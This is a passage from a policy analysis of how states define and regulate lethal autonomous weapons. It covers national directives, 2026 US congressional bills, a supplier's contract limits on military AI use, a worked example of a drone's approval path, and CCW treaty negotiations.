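In 2018 China said it would support a ban on the use of fully autonomous weapons, though not on their development. This surprised people who had expected a major military power to resist any ban. China's definition, which its 2022 working paper in Geneva repeated, makes the offer much less surprising. An unacceptable autonomous weapon has these features:

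1. It carries enough explosive or other means to kill.
2. No person intervenes or exercises control during the whole task.
3. Nobody can stop it once it has started.
4. It kills and maims regardless of conditions, circumstances and targets.
5. It learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

The ban is usually read as covering only weapons that meet all five conditions. Each condition exempts more weapons, and the last three together exempt nearly every weapon an army would want. A drone that finds and attacks soldiers without supervision is exempt if it has an off switch, if it is selective because it attacks only people who match a stored profile, or if its software stays the same after launch.

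A state that adopts such a definition can announce that it supports a ban, win credit from the many governments that want one, and keep every autonomous weapon it owns or is developing. It can also criticise rivals for refusing to join.

A more charitable interpretation is that states agree most easily to ban weapons that nobody defends, and that an early ban can prevent a weapon from ever becoming normal. In 1995 members of the CCW banned lasers designed to blind people permanently before any army had come to depend on them. But those lasers could have been very useful to an army, whereas a weapon that its owner cannot stop, and that attacks its owner's troops as readily as the enemy's, has little appeal, so banning it prevents very little.

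The list would be far stricter if any one of the last three features were enough to make an unsupervised lethal weapon unacceptable. The ban would then cover a loitering munition that nobody could recall after launch. Officials reading another government's proposal should therefore check whether "and" or "or" joins its conditions.

### Six systems under the five positions

The table compares the positions on six systems. In it, the ship's gun is in automatic mode, and the drone finishing an attack keeps to the target a person selected. "Allowed" means no rule about the type of weapon forbids the system, though a particular attack could still be unlawful.

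| System | Approval of every attack | ICRC proposal | Ban only on weapons with no lawful use | Flexible human judgment | Existing law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's missile-defence gun | Forbidden without an exception | Allowed | Allowed, with the crew able to switch it off | Allowed | Allowed |
| Loitering anti-radar weapon | Forbidden | Allowed against military radars, within limits | Allowed, with limits on area and time | Allowed if commanders understand its behaviour | Allowed if the expected harm to civilians is not excessive |
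| Drone that finishes an attack a person began | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed if the target is still lawful |
| Drone that picks vehicles in a set area | Forbidden | Tanks allowed, civilian vans forbidden | Allowed, with limits on area and time | Depends on what officials consider appropriate | Allowed if it can distinguish military vehicles |
| Drone that picks people | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed if any lawful use exists | Depends on what officials consider appropriate | Allowed if it can recognise civilians, the wounded and people surrendering |
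| Software that recommends targets for approval | Allowed | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Allowed if people verify the targets |

All five positions permit the drone that finishes an attack. Most of the documented military gain from autonomy comes from this kind of drone, so a government that chose a strict position would give up less military advantage than its generals may fear. Only the strictest position is hard to reconcile with the ship's gun.

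The positions differ more sharply over drones that choose which vehicles to attack. The ICRC's limit would still let these drones attack tanks and other equipment that is military by nature, but not the ordinary vans in which Russia moves supplies. Ukraine would lose a valuable target for such drones, though an operator could still choose a van and attack it. Civilians who drive similar vans would be considerably safer.

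Some cases depend on how people describe the target. The chair of the Group of Governmental Experts explained in September that officers may identify a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation, which differs from giving the weapon a class of targets and letting it decide which to attack. If an officer marks five trucks in a convoy and the drone decides which to hit first, people have arguably chosen the targets. If the officer tells the drone to attack any military truck that enters a valley, the drone chooses the targets and meets the agreed definition of an autonomous weapon.

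The ICRC would prohibit the drone that selects people as targets, while the three looser positions would not. A government can use this row to check whether it accepts the arguments about dignity and surrender or is mainly worried about civilian deaths.

No position forbids software that recommends targets, although software of this kind ranked the targets in Iran. The strictest rule allows it because a person approves each target. The ICRC proposal and the next two positions do not apply to it.

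### What limits on area and time do

Several of these positions rely on limits, and a simple calculation shows how much a limit can achieve. Suppose a weapon searches 20 square kilometres of countryside for military vehicles. The area has five civilian vehicles per square kilometre, and the weapon mistakes one in a hundred of them for a target.

expected wrongful attacks = civilian objects per square kilometre × area searched × chance of misidentifying each

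5 × 20 × 0.01 = 1

If the user confines the weapon to 2 square kilometres, the figure falls to a tenth:

5 × 2 × 0.01 = 0.1

The calculation assumes that the weapon examines each vehicle once, that the vehicles are evenly spread and stationary, and that each has the same chance of being misidentified. It also assumes that the weapon has enough ammunition to attack everything it mistakes for a target and that nobody intervenes. The result is an average. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful attack is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, with 100 civilian vehicles and just under 10 per cent with ten.

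Time matters because civilians move. Suppose a road crosses the smaller area and brings in 30 new civilian vehicles per hour, and the weapon also examines each of these once.

| Time over 2 square kilometres | Civilian vehicles examined | Expected wrongful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A single quick search | 10 | 0.10 |
| 10 minutes | 15 | 0.15 |
| 1 hour | 40 | 0.40 |
| 6 hours | 190 | 1.90 |

In six hours over the small area, the weapon is expected to make nearly twice as many wrongful attacks as in one quick search of the large area. Limiting the area without limiting the time therefore achieves much less than it appears to.

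Circling can also increase the risk when nothing new enters the area. If the weapon classifies the same ten vehicles ten times, with an independent 1 per cent chance of error each time, each vehicle has a 9.6 per cent chance of being misidentified at some point. The expected number of wrongful attacks rises to 0.96, almost what it was before the user reduced the area. In practice the errors would not be fully independent, since a vehicle that the software has classified correctly once will probably look much the same a minute later.

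A rule that limits a weapon's search to 2 square kilometres is fairly strict for farmland but useless for a town. In a town with 500 civilian objects per square kilometre, searching that area would be expected to produce ten wrongful attacks. To reduce the expected number to 0.1, the user would have to confine the weapon to 0.02 square kilometres, a square with sides of about 140 metres. A better rule would cap the number of civilian objects the weapon is expected to encounter.

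The limit also makes a weapon less useful militarily. If the target could be anywhere in the original 20 square kilometres, a weapon confined to 2 has only a one-in-ten chance of being in the right place. An army could send ten weapons, each to its own small area, but together they would search all 20 square kilometres and the expected number of wrongful attacks would be 1 again. A rule should therefore apply to the whole operation as well as to each weapon. Small areas protect civilians when people know roughly where the target is, because the weapon then doesn't have to search elsewhere.

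The 1 per cent error rate is the least reliable number in the calculation. It may come from tests in clear weather, and errors may cluster. If the software always mistakes one model of tractor for a military vehicle, it could make no errors in nine villages and then attack every tractor of that model at a market in the tenth. A cap on the number of attacks limits the damage even when the estimated error rate is badly wrong.

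### Common drafting failures

Even a sensible government position can lose most of its effect through its wording, especially its definitions. British military doctrine once reserved the term "autonomous" for systems able to understand "higher-level intent and direction". No weapon of the time could do this, so Britain could oppose autonomous weapons without giving anything up.

The definition agreed in September 2026 is much better in this respect. It covers a combination of weapons and technology "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life, without intervention by its operator. The chair of the talks stated on the record that the purpose a state designed the system for makes no difference. A ministry therefore cannot avoid the definition by calling an armed drone a surveillance aircraft or promising that crews will use the manual mode.

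A definition can also be too broad. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari discusses wording that requires the components only to operate "together". Earlier drafts required functional integration, which would have excluded a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. Sari argues that under the new wording, parts of a sensor network might count as parts of a weapon just because they can contribute to an attack, and states might then have to give them a legal review. A ministry faced with that much work will be tempted to interpret the whole definition narrowly.

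Diplomats have argued over such details for years. Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, describes a session at which delegations discussed the chair's revised definition on Thursday and new wording from the ICRC on Friday. A national ministry can avoid some of this argument by listing which existing weapons its definition includes and which it excludes. A definition that includes no existing weapons is too narrow.

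Another common failure is to leave out decision-support systems. If a rule applies only when nobody intervenes, armies can easily avoid it by requiring an operator to press "approve", however carelessly. Stop Killer Robots mentions reports linking military AI to civilian harm in Iran and Gaza, but the rules it asks for would mainly govern autonomous weapons. A government that wants to prevent another Minab needs a separate rule on recommended targets, covering how old the intelligence can be and how much time each reviewer gets.

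Exceptions for "defence" are risky because nearly every government describes its wars as defensive. Even a narrower term such as "self-protection" can cover a great deal. Türkiye said in September that it understood the text to permit autonomous functions within a mission that a person had authorised, "including for self-protection and navigation". Autonomous navigation is fairly harmless, but a drone allowed to protect itself could fire at a soldier who raises a rifle towards it. It would then be an anti-personnel autonomous weapon, even if the state using it had banned such weapons.

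"Guns fixed to crewed ships may automatically engage incoming missiles and uncrewed aircraft" leaves much less room for argument than "defensive systems are exempt".

Finally, a rule may cover a weapon as a state bought it but not as the state later modifies it. A drone that passed its legal review as an anti-tank weapon could receive a new target profile overnight and start attacking people. France, Norway and the United States said in September that the rules for modified weapons were missing or needed more work. A government can close this gap at home by treating a weapon with a changed target profile as a new weapon and prohibiting its use until a named official has approved it.

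## Writing the position into national rules

Treating a weapon with a changed target profile as a new weapon works only if some document requires an officer to withdraw the old one from use. That document may be a statute, a ministry directive, an order for a single operation or a supplier contract. A defence minister can rewrite a directive but not a statute, so it makes sense to put prohibitions in a statute, procedures in a directive, and limits on area and time in orders that commanders can tighten for a particular place.

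Whatever the document, the rules need several parts, and a weakness in one can undo the others.

| Part | What it decides | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | Which weapons the rules cover | They leave out weapons that a person supervises |
| Legal review | Whether armed forces can use the weapon lawfully, and under what conditions | The conditions never reach the unit that uses it |
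| Testing | How often the weapon makes mistakes | The tests use good weather and an enemy who does nothing |
| Senior approval | Who takes responsibility for building and fielding it | The official who promotes the weapon also approves it |
| Training | Whether users know when the software is likely to fail | It covers only how to operate the controls |
| Records | What an investigator can reconstruct | Only the manufacturer can read them |
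| Waivers | Who may skip a step, and for how long | They have no expiry date |
| Contracts | What the supplier must disclose and may refuse | The ministry cannot inspect software updates |

### Legal review

Most of the law on weapons reviews comes from Article 36 (the source of the campaign group's name) of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The article requires a state that develops or buys a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States never ratified the protocol but requires reviews under its own directives.

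In a legal review, lawyers assess a weapon in its expected use, so even a drone that confuses tractors with tanks can be approved for use in empty desert. Their approval doesn't show that the weapon is lawful outside the conditions attached to it.

States also organise reviews differently. In Britain, military lawyers at the defence ministry's doctrine centre conduct them. Sweden uses a delegation with legal, military, medical and technical members, so doctors and engineers can question the lawyers' assumptions. A mixed panel seems better suited to autonomous weapons, because their legality depends heavily on an error rate that lawyers cannot check by themselves.

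Neither arrangement specifies how much human control a state should require. Britain's 2022 policy on military AI rules out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", a standard about as flexible as the American one. A later British directive makes each defence organisation appoint a senior officer responsible for its use of AI. Parliament can question that officer, but the officer still has no minimum level of human control to enforce.

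### What the American directive requires

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012 and last rewrote it in January 2023. It requires senior approval for most autonomous weapons twice, before development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve at both stages. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve before development, and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding.

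These officials must be satisfied that the weapon will complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask for new instructions. They must also be satisfied that its designers have reduced the likelihood and consequences of failure, including failure caused by hacking, that testers have tried it in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and that lawyers have reviewed it.

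Several kinds of weapon skip the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, whose operator may select a specific group of targets instead of a single one;
- supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided that they aim at equipment and not at people;
- supervised weapons that protect deployed unmanned vehicles in the same way;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as jammers.

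The directive does not apply to mines, cyber tools, unguided munitions or unarmed drones. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, but not the legal review, in cases of urgent military need.

None of this sets a minimum level of human control. The weapon must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The United States told the Geneva talks in 2018 that the appropriate level varies with the weapon, the setting and the function. It said that deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon can count as judgment, even without manual control. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the requirement has lacked a clear definition.

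The directive's main strength is that three senior people with different jobs must approve an autonomous weapon, and any of them can refuse. But if all three want the weapon, they can't tell from the standard whether they have gone too far.

### The order to rewrite it

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, which gave the defense secretary 90 days to update the directive and required an annual review of it. The new version must account for rapidly changing AI and ensure the "deliberate adoption" of systems that respect the chain of command.

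Crowell & Moring's *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing for clients, warns that the update could signal a major change in policy on autonomous warfare. The order does not settle whether the update will tighten or loosen the directive. "Respect the chain of command" could mean that a weapon must stay within its commander's instructions, which would be a real limit, or only that nobody outside the chain, such as a supplier, may interfere. The rest of the memorandum makes a looser directive more likely, since its main purpose is faster adoption. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the memorandum calls for removing barriers to rapid deployment and giving national security staff the most advanced models without delay.

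The deadline fell on 3 September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met it, or what any new text changed. An annual review can be useful for software that changes every few weeks, but a limit that survives one review may be dropped in the next. Members of Congress had already begun trying to put parts of the directive into law, where a defense secretary could not remove them.

### Three bills with three standards

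Senator Mark Kelly introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* on 4 June, the day before the memorandum. Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed followed on 8 June with the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*. In July Representative Don Beyer introduced the *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026*. Its sponsors include the Republican Tom Barrett, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026).

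| Clause | Coons-Reed | Kelly | Beyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | "Ultimate human responsibility" | "Human command responsibility" |
| Human role | Monitor the weapon and be able to deactivate it | Supervise and stop it "when appropriate given system design" | "Oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for intentionally lethal use |
| Who checks the weapon | The research under secretary, before development and before fielding | The Pentagon's test director, before fielding an unsupervised weapon | Nobody new, because the bill regulates each use |
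| When a new check is due | After three years | After a significant software update or a change of environment | Not applicable |
| Waiver | For the updated legal review, in a conflict or for a "compelling national interest" | None | None |
| Defensive weapons | Exempt if supervised and aimed at equipment | No ban on supervised interceptors | Missile defence and similar systems exempt |
| Nuclear weapons | AI may not decide to launch them | No rule | No rule |

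The Coons-Reed bill is the longest and apparently the strictest. It sorts autonomous weapons into two "levels of human judgment", which are actually based on the risk to life if a weapon fails to act as designed. Level 1 means little or no risk, and Level 2 means moderate or high risk. A weapon could therefore be Level 2 whether a person approves every shot or nobody watches it.

A weapon's level also makes little difference. The bill doesn't require more oversight of a Level 2 weapon than of a Level 1 weapon, although Coons and Reed (2026) describe the levels as scaling human oversight to risk in their summary of the bill, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026*. The higher level changes the requirements only for other AI software, which then needs a privacy assessment.

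The grading of that other software is stranger still, because it leaves out harm to civilians. A program is Level 2 if it uses certain private data or if its failure would severely affect the department's ability to carry out the program's mission. Targeting software could qualify as high-risk because a failure would disrupt a bombing campaign, but not because it might send a missile into a school.

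The Coons-Reed bill would be weaker than the 2023 directive in two respects. First, it leaves verification to the research under secretary, who has to consult the vice chairman only before fielding, and it removes the policy under secretary's power to refuse. Second, it lets the research under secretary waive an updated legal review, the one step that cannot be waived under the directive. The bill permits this waiver "for longer than one year", which sets no upper limit but may be a slip for "no longer than one year".

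The last of its ten exemptions covers weapons that no operator continuously monitors. To apply this exemption, the secretary must review the weapon, find it safer and more reliable for the intended use than verified alternatives with continuous supervision, and notify the congressional defense committees. The weapon becomes exempt if no committee objects within 30 days.

The idea is defensible, because if an unsupervised weapon really does make fewer mistakes, requiring a supervisor could lead to more deaths. But the department decides which alternatives to verify, and so which weapons the new one has to outperform. The bill also doesn't require anyone to keep a means of deactivating an exempt weapon or to renew its verification. The testing clause probably doesn't apply either, because it covers only systems subject to the bill's general policy. The ban on lethal force without "appropriate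 levels of human judgment" still applies, but it depends on the same undefined phrase.

Kelly's bill has better oversight procedures. The test director, who does not develop weapons, would have to certify any weapon that can select and attack targets without supervision. A separate team would first have to try to jam, deceive and manipulate it. Records would have to cover the data used to select the target, the weapon's decision logic and what the operator did. Operators would be tested regularly on identifying targets manually, and could report unreliable weapons without fear of punishment.

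Kelly also proposes a central database of incidents, modelled on aviation safety reporting. It would include cases where software selected a wrong target that nobody attacked. A department could then see a pattern of errors before anyone died, and learn from reviewers' rejections of bad proposals, which normally go unrecorded.

The phrase "when appropriate given system design" weakens the duties to provide supervision, a way to stop an attack and a fallback to manual control. If engineers build a drone without a radio link, supervision is arguably not appropriate to its design. The drone would then comply because it has no link, which is the feature that should have been scrutinised under the rule. If the phrase were deleted, the department would have to ask Congress for an exception.

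Beyer's bill is short but has the strictest clause of the three. For five years, a commander or operator would have to verify any target of an autonomous or AI-enabled system with a second source "not exclusively generated by artificial intelligence". Read literally, the clause would bar most weapons that choose their own targets outside missile defence, because nobody can verify a target that the weapon has not yet chosen. Officials might avoid that result by verifying a class of target, such as trucks in a certain valley, but the bill does not specify whether this is enough.

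The clause would do some good for software that recommends targets, but it requires a second source without requiring a recent one. An old entry that analysts had typed into a database would satisfy the clause. The clause would not have stopped the strike on Minab, where the error was in such an entry. A maximum age for the second source would fix this.

Beyer's other main requirement is much looser. The word "or" in "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" means oversight alone is enough, so a person watching twenty drones could satisfy the requirement. It also applies only to an "intentionally lethal purpose", and a commander could say that the purpose of attacking a truck is to destroy the truck.

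### What Congress kept

In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee put rules on autonomous weapons into its draft of the annual defence authorisation act. According to the Arms Control Association, the text largely follows Coons-Reed and includes substantial parts of Kelly's bill. The Republican majority accepted it.

The committee took four provisions from Coons-Reed: the duty to exercise appropriate human judgment, the formal review process, the testing criteria and the declared aim to "maximize uses" of autonomy. It took four more from Kelly: ultimate human responsibility, mechanisms for intervention and manual control, records of target selection, and the incident store. The ban on AI decisions about nuclear weapons covers both launch and detonation, but the committee did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to keep AI out of nuclear targeting.

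The test director would have to ensure that the weapons work against adaptive enemies, yet the Pentagon's budget request for the year cut funding for the director's office by two-thirds. When there are too few testers, required tests are either delayed or superficial, and in wartime there will be pressure to avoid delays.

Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes the draft as essentially banning lethal force without appropriate human judgment. The headline overstates the draft, because "appropriate" sets no minimum level of human judgment. *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell, 2026) also finds important gaps in the protection of civilians.

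Other proposals would do more to regulate software that recommends targets. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the House draft would make the Pentagon write guidelines for AI that recommends targets or "materially influences" decisions on force. Senator Adam Schiff's *HALO Act Text* (2026) covers AI that generates, ranks or recommends targets, but only in systems that count as autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons, so it may not cover a planning program on an analyst's screen.

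The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on 8 December, based on its own bill and the one the House had passed in July. It is not yet clear which autonomous-weapons clauses survived. The opening titles of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, on procurement and research, include sections on autonomous defences against small drones and on the autonomy of unmanned ships. There is no section heading in these titles for a general rule on human judgment. This is weak evidence of what survived, because the equivalent titles of the committee's own *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) had no such heading either.

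The first things to compare between the June draft and the final act are the exemption for unmonitored weapons, the waiver of legal review and the phrase "given system design". A conference committee can change what the law permits by altering any one of these, even if it keeps every heading.

### Whether a supplier may set the limit

With no rule from Congress, the AI company Anthropic tried to impose one by contract. The military was already using its model Claude on classified networks, and Anthropic wanted to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose.

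Anthropic's objection to the weapons was mainly about reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not dependable enough to select and attack targets without human involvement, but he did not rule out such weapons permanently. The Pentagon replied that a private company should not decide how the armed forces operate, and that it had no plans for the uses Anthropic feared.

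The talks collapsed in late February 2026. Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with a phase-out period, and Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic sued, and the first court rulings were mixed. The air campaign against Iran began the day after Trump's order, with Claude still in use inside Maven. Neither of Anthropic's exclusions covered this use, because people approved the targets.

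The June memorandum extended the Pentagon's position to the whole industry. Crowell & Moring report that it orders agencies to terminate contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. Contracts must also bar suppliers from disabling or degrading important systems without federal approval, according to Small Wars Journal.

The second of these rules is easier to defend than the first. A company that could switch off a model during a battle would have power over soldiers' lives without answering to voters or courts-martial. It might also misunderstand what was happening, since it would not see the classified intelligence. Even people who share Anthropic's view of autonomous weapons should be uneasy about this power, because the next supplier to use it may have worse motives.

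Refusing in advance to sell a product for a certain use is different, because the military can look elsewhere and nobody loses a weapon in the middle of an operation. The supplier may also know about limits that the buyer does not. If engineers have never tested a model on infrared images of vehicles, a contract that excludes this use gives the army useful information, as a crane's load limit does for its operator. If a government punishes suppliers for stating such limits, they will probably disclose fewer of them.

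But private refusals are a poor way to set national policy. Each refusal binds only one company's product, and a competitor may accept the terms the first rejected. Different suppliers could also impose different levels of control on weapons in the same brigade. Elected legislators should set the limit for all suppliers.

The argument for leaving limits on use to the law has a drawback for the Pentagon, however. A contract that allows "any lawful use" protects people only as far as the law does, and American law sets no minimum level of human control over autonomous weapons. If Congress prohibited a specific class of weapon, the contract could refer to the statute, and a supplier would have much less to negotiate.

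A reasonable contract would make the supplier disclose test results and known failures, give the government's testers access to every update, and forbid remote shutdown during operations. It would also let the supplier refuse uses the product was not built for. The 2026 defence act laid some of the groundwork. According to the Institute for Law & AI, it required a standard way of assessing AI models and guidelines for buying them.

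### One drone from design to attack

Suppose the US Army wants a drone that searches for military trucks. An officer draws a five-square-kilometre box on a map, and the drone has 30 minutes to find a truck and attack it. An operator can watch and abort the attack as long as the radio link works. The drone is an autonomous weapon, but a waiver or an exemption could let it through at several points. The steps below follow the 2023 directive and then show what the bills would change.

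1. Classification. If the operator selects a particular convoy and the drone merely chooses a truck from it, the program office can call the drone semi-autonomous and avoid senior review. The directive prevents the most obvious abuse by treating a weapon with both modes as autonomous. It is harder to prevent a unit from receiving the second mode later, in a software update.

2. Defensive use. The office could instead describe the drone as protection for unmanned supply vehicles. Supervised weapons that defend such vehicles by attacking equipment skip the senior review, and the Coons-Reed bill would exempt them too. A truck is equipment, although it usually has a driver. An exemption limited to uncrewed targets would close this route.

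3. Approval to develop. If neither exemption applies, three senior officials must approve the drone. The deputy secretary can waive this in an urgent military need. Under Coons-Reed, the research under secretary alone would verify it, with no general waiver at this stage.

4. Legal review. The lawyers approve the drone only for open country with few civilian vehicles. Under the directive nobody can waive the legal review. Coons-Reed would allow the research under secretary to waive the updated review before fielding, just when the lawyers would first have results from realistic tests.

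5. Testing. The drone finds 95 of 100 trucks on a desert range. The important question is how often it attacks something else, particularly when the enemy hides supplies in civilian vans. Kelly's bill would require hostile testing and a certificate from the test director. This step could weaken even without a waiver, because the proposed cut would leave the test office with a third of its previous budget.

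6. The first update. Six months after fielding, the enemy switches to vans and the army adds vans to the target profile. The directive requires new approval if a changed target set creates fundamentally different risks. Under Coons-Reed, a "substantially similar variant" of a verified weapon also counts as verified for three years. If engineers update the software every two weeks, 78 updates could follow under one verification, and the bill does not define how similar the last must be to the first. Kelly's bill would require retesting after any "significant" update, and adding vans should certainly count as one.

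7. The radio link. Jamming makes supervision unreliable, so the army wants to send the drone out without it. This is the exemption for weapons that nobody continuously monitors. The secretary declares the drone safer than the supervised version, which now crashes or misses because of the jamming, and informs the committees. Thirty days later it is exempt unless one of them has objected. Reliability against trucks could easily hide a higher risk to vans, so the comparison should count wrongful attacks separately from missed targets.

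8. The attack. A lieutenant draws the box around a market town because a report places trucks there. Beyer's bill would require somebody to verify the target first, which might stop the launch. Under the other rules, the lieutenant's own judgment is the last check, and it depends on whether the lawyers' condition about open country appears on the screen or only in a file in Washington.

All of this can happen without any official acting in bad faith. The office chooses the convenient category, a busy under secretary accepts that two versions are similar, and a committee says nothing for a month. A drone that lawyers approved for attacking trucks in open country is then hunting unsupervised for vans in a town.

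The rules on the update and the radio link are the most worth tightening, because both come after the careful reviews and change what the weapon does. A rule could suspend a weapon's approval whenever its target profile, its permitted environment or the means of stopping it changes, until lawyers and testers have checked the change. In an emergency, the defense secretary could lift the suspension for 30 days by sending Congress a signed explanation, and renewal would require a vote in Congress. Engineers could also build the lawyers' conditions into the drone's map, so that operators cannot assign it a box drawn around a town.

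## Agreeing limits with other states and checking them

National rules bind only the armed forces of the state that writes them. A government that wants a rival to accept the same limits has to decide where to negotiate, how binding the agreement should be and how each side would detect cheating. Its choice of forum is limited because the states with the most advanced weapons prefer to negotiate where they can block proposals.

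### Where to negotiate

| Route | What a government gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| CCW protocol | The major military powers take part, and a protocol is law for every state that joins it | Any one of the 128 parties can block it |
| Treaty through the UN General Assembly | A majority can adopt the text | States that vote against it will probably stay out |
| Treaty outside the UN | Willing states choose the rules and the pace | Major powers will probably stay out, and the treaty has no UN vote behind it |
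| Political declaration | Quick to agree and easy to revise | It has no legal force, so the next government can drop it |
| Bilateral understanding | Two rivals can deal with the dangers between them, partly in secret | It does nothing about any other state |

The CCW's weapons rules are mostly in its five protocols, and a state can join some without joining others. The most recent protocol dates from 2003. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, attributes the long gap since then partly to the consensus rule.

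Article 8 of the convention offers a partial way round this by letting a majority of the parties call a conference on a new protocol. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), 70 of the 128 parties already want to negotiate, which would be enough. But the article requires the conference to adopt any protocol in the same way as the convention itself, which states adopted by consensus in 1980, so the majority probably couldn't adopt one if other parties objected.

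Supporters of a ban on landmines faced the same obstacle in 1996, when CCW members tightened their rules on mines without prohibiting them. Canada invited every state that wanted a ban to negotiate one outside the convention, and 122 states signed the resulting treaty in Ottawa in December 1997. Norway led a similar effort on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, and states adopted a treaty banning them in 2008.

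Members of the landmine treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel joined neither that treaty nor the one banning cluster munitions, although the stigma attached to these weapons had some effect even there. Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster bombs, stopped making them in 2016, citing weak orders and the political climate. But in 2023 the United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions from its stocks. By early 2026 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, had left the landmine treaty.

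These treaties are an imperfect model for autonomous weapons because compliance would be harder to demonstrate. A state can show that it has given up landmines by destroying them in front of witnesses, but it may give up autonomous attacks on people by deleting a function from a drone that it keeps.

If a consensus forum blocked a treaty on autonomous weapons, its supporters could take it to the UN General Assembly, provided they had a finished text. Supporters of the Arms Trade Treaty did this in 2013, after Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked it in March at a UN conference that worked by consensus. Within a week, the General Assembly adopted the treaty by 154 votes to 3, with Russia, China and India among those abstaining.

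Many states do not want to leave the CCW. According to a United Nations transcript, Russia told the September preparatory meeting that discussing the subject elsewhere would be counterproductive. Any state that opposes new rules has a reason to prefer the CCW, where it can block them. But South Africa, which wants a negotiating mandate, also warned that talks in several places would deepen divisions.

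A political declaration needs no ratification and avoids most arguments about wording. The United States launched one on military AI in 2023, and more than fifty states have endorsed it. It commits them to principles such as careful testing but bans no weapon. At the September meeting, Switzerland suggested combining legally binding elements with others that are only politically binding. This could work if the legally binding part were short and the rest covered technical practices that change quickly.

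### What the experts agreed on human control

The Group of Governmental Experts adopted its report on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings. Under the report, "control and human judgment" must ensure that attacks comply with the law. Delegations argued at length over the order of those words. *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean magazine Hankyoreh 21, reports that the June draft had "human judgment and control". Portugal and Pakistan wanted to keep that wording because the new order could be read as requiring only the judgment to be human, which would allow control by a machine.

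Pakistan had distinguished judgment from control in 2025. Judgment answers legal questions, such as whether the target is lawful and whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. Control is the power to act on those answers by starting an attack, stopping it, or changing its method or target. Both are necessary, because someone who can judge an attack but not stop it cannot act on that judgment, so there was good reason to argue about the word order.

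The agreed text is also loose about when people must exercise control. Italy's delegate said they may exercise it "directly or indirectly". A commander who sets a search area in the morning could claim indirect control over an attack that afternoon. The United States, like Türkiye, has denied that such words create a new legal standard. In 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, it called "human judgment and control" a new term and not a requirement of humanitarian law.

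The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, described the report's prohibitions as part of an affirmation of humanitarian law. They therefore add little to what is already illegal. Besides the deletions that campaigners criticised most, Hankyoreh 21 lists several other clauses that were in the June draft but not in the final report:

- States should not make, acquire, stockpile or transfer weapons that nobody could use lawfully.
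- A weapon should not substantially change its targets or mission without human action or approval.
- States should limit how many attacks a weapon may carry out by itself.
- States should review a weapon again after changes that affect how it identifies, selects or attacks targets.

States disagreed over a draft clause banning the use of a weapon whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit. Israel objected that the law requires a reasonable effort to estimate harm from the information available before an attack, but does not require users to foresee a weapon's effects before using it. The United States considered the clause redundant because another paragraph already required lawful use. Austria replied that the clause had been in the draft for a long time without objection.

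The clause required users to anticipate a weapon's effects only as far as humanitarian law demands, so it would hardly have prohibited anything lawful. Israel is right that no commander can foresee everything a weapon will do, but the clause did not require that. It was valuable because officers would have learned from it that uncertainty about the weapon itself can make an attack illegal. The American objection is legally harder to answer, but states often repeat a general duty in a treaty because soldiers need to know how it applies to a particular weapon.

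### How states reached the decision of 21 November

The experts' report left the next step to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November. Governments came with very different ideas of what the group should do.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama made the most ambitious proposal. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) describes their plan for 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol within one year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower version on 23 October.

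The United States wanted voluntary norms. In September it had asked for a mandate of several years, with more sessions and subgroups for legal and technical issues. It later proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Russia wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion. It also raised procedural objections at the conference, according to Jurist.

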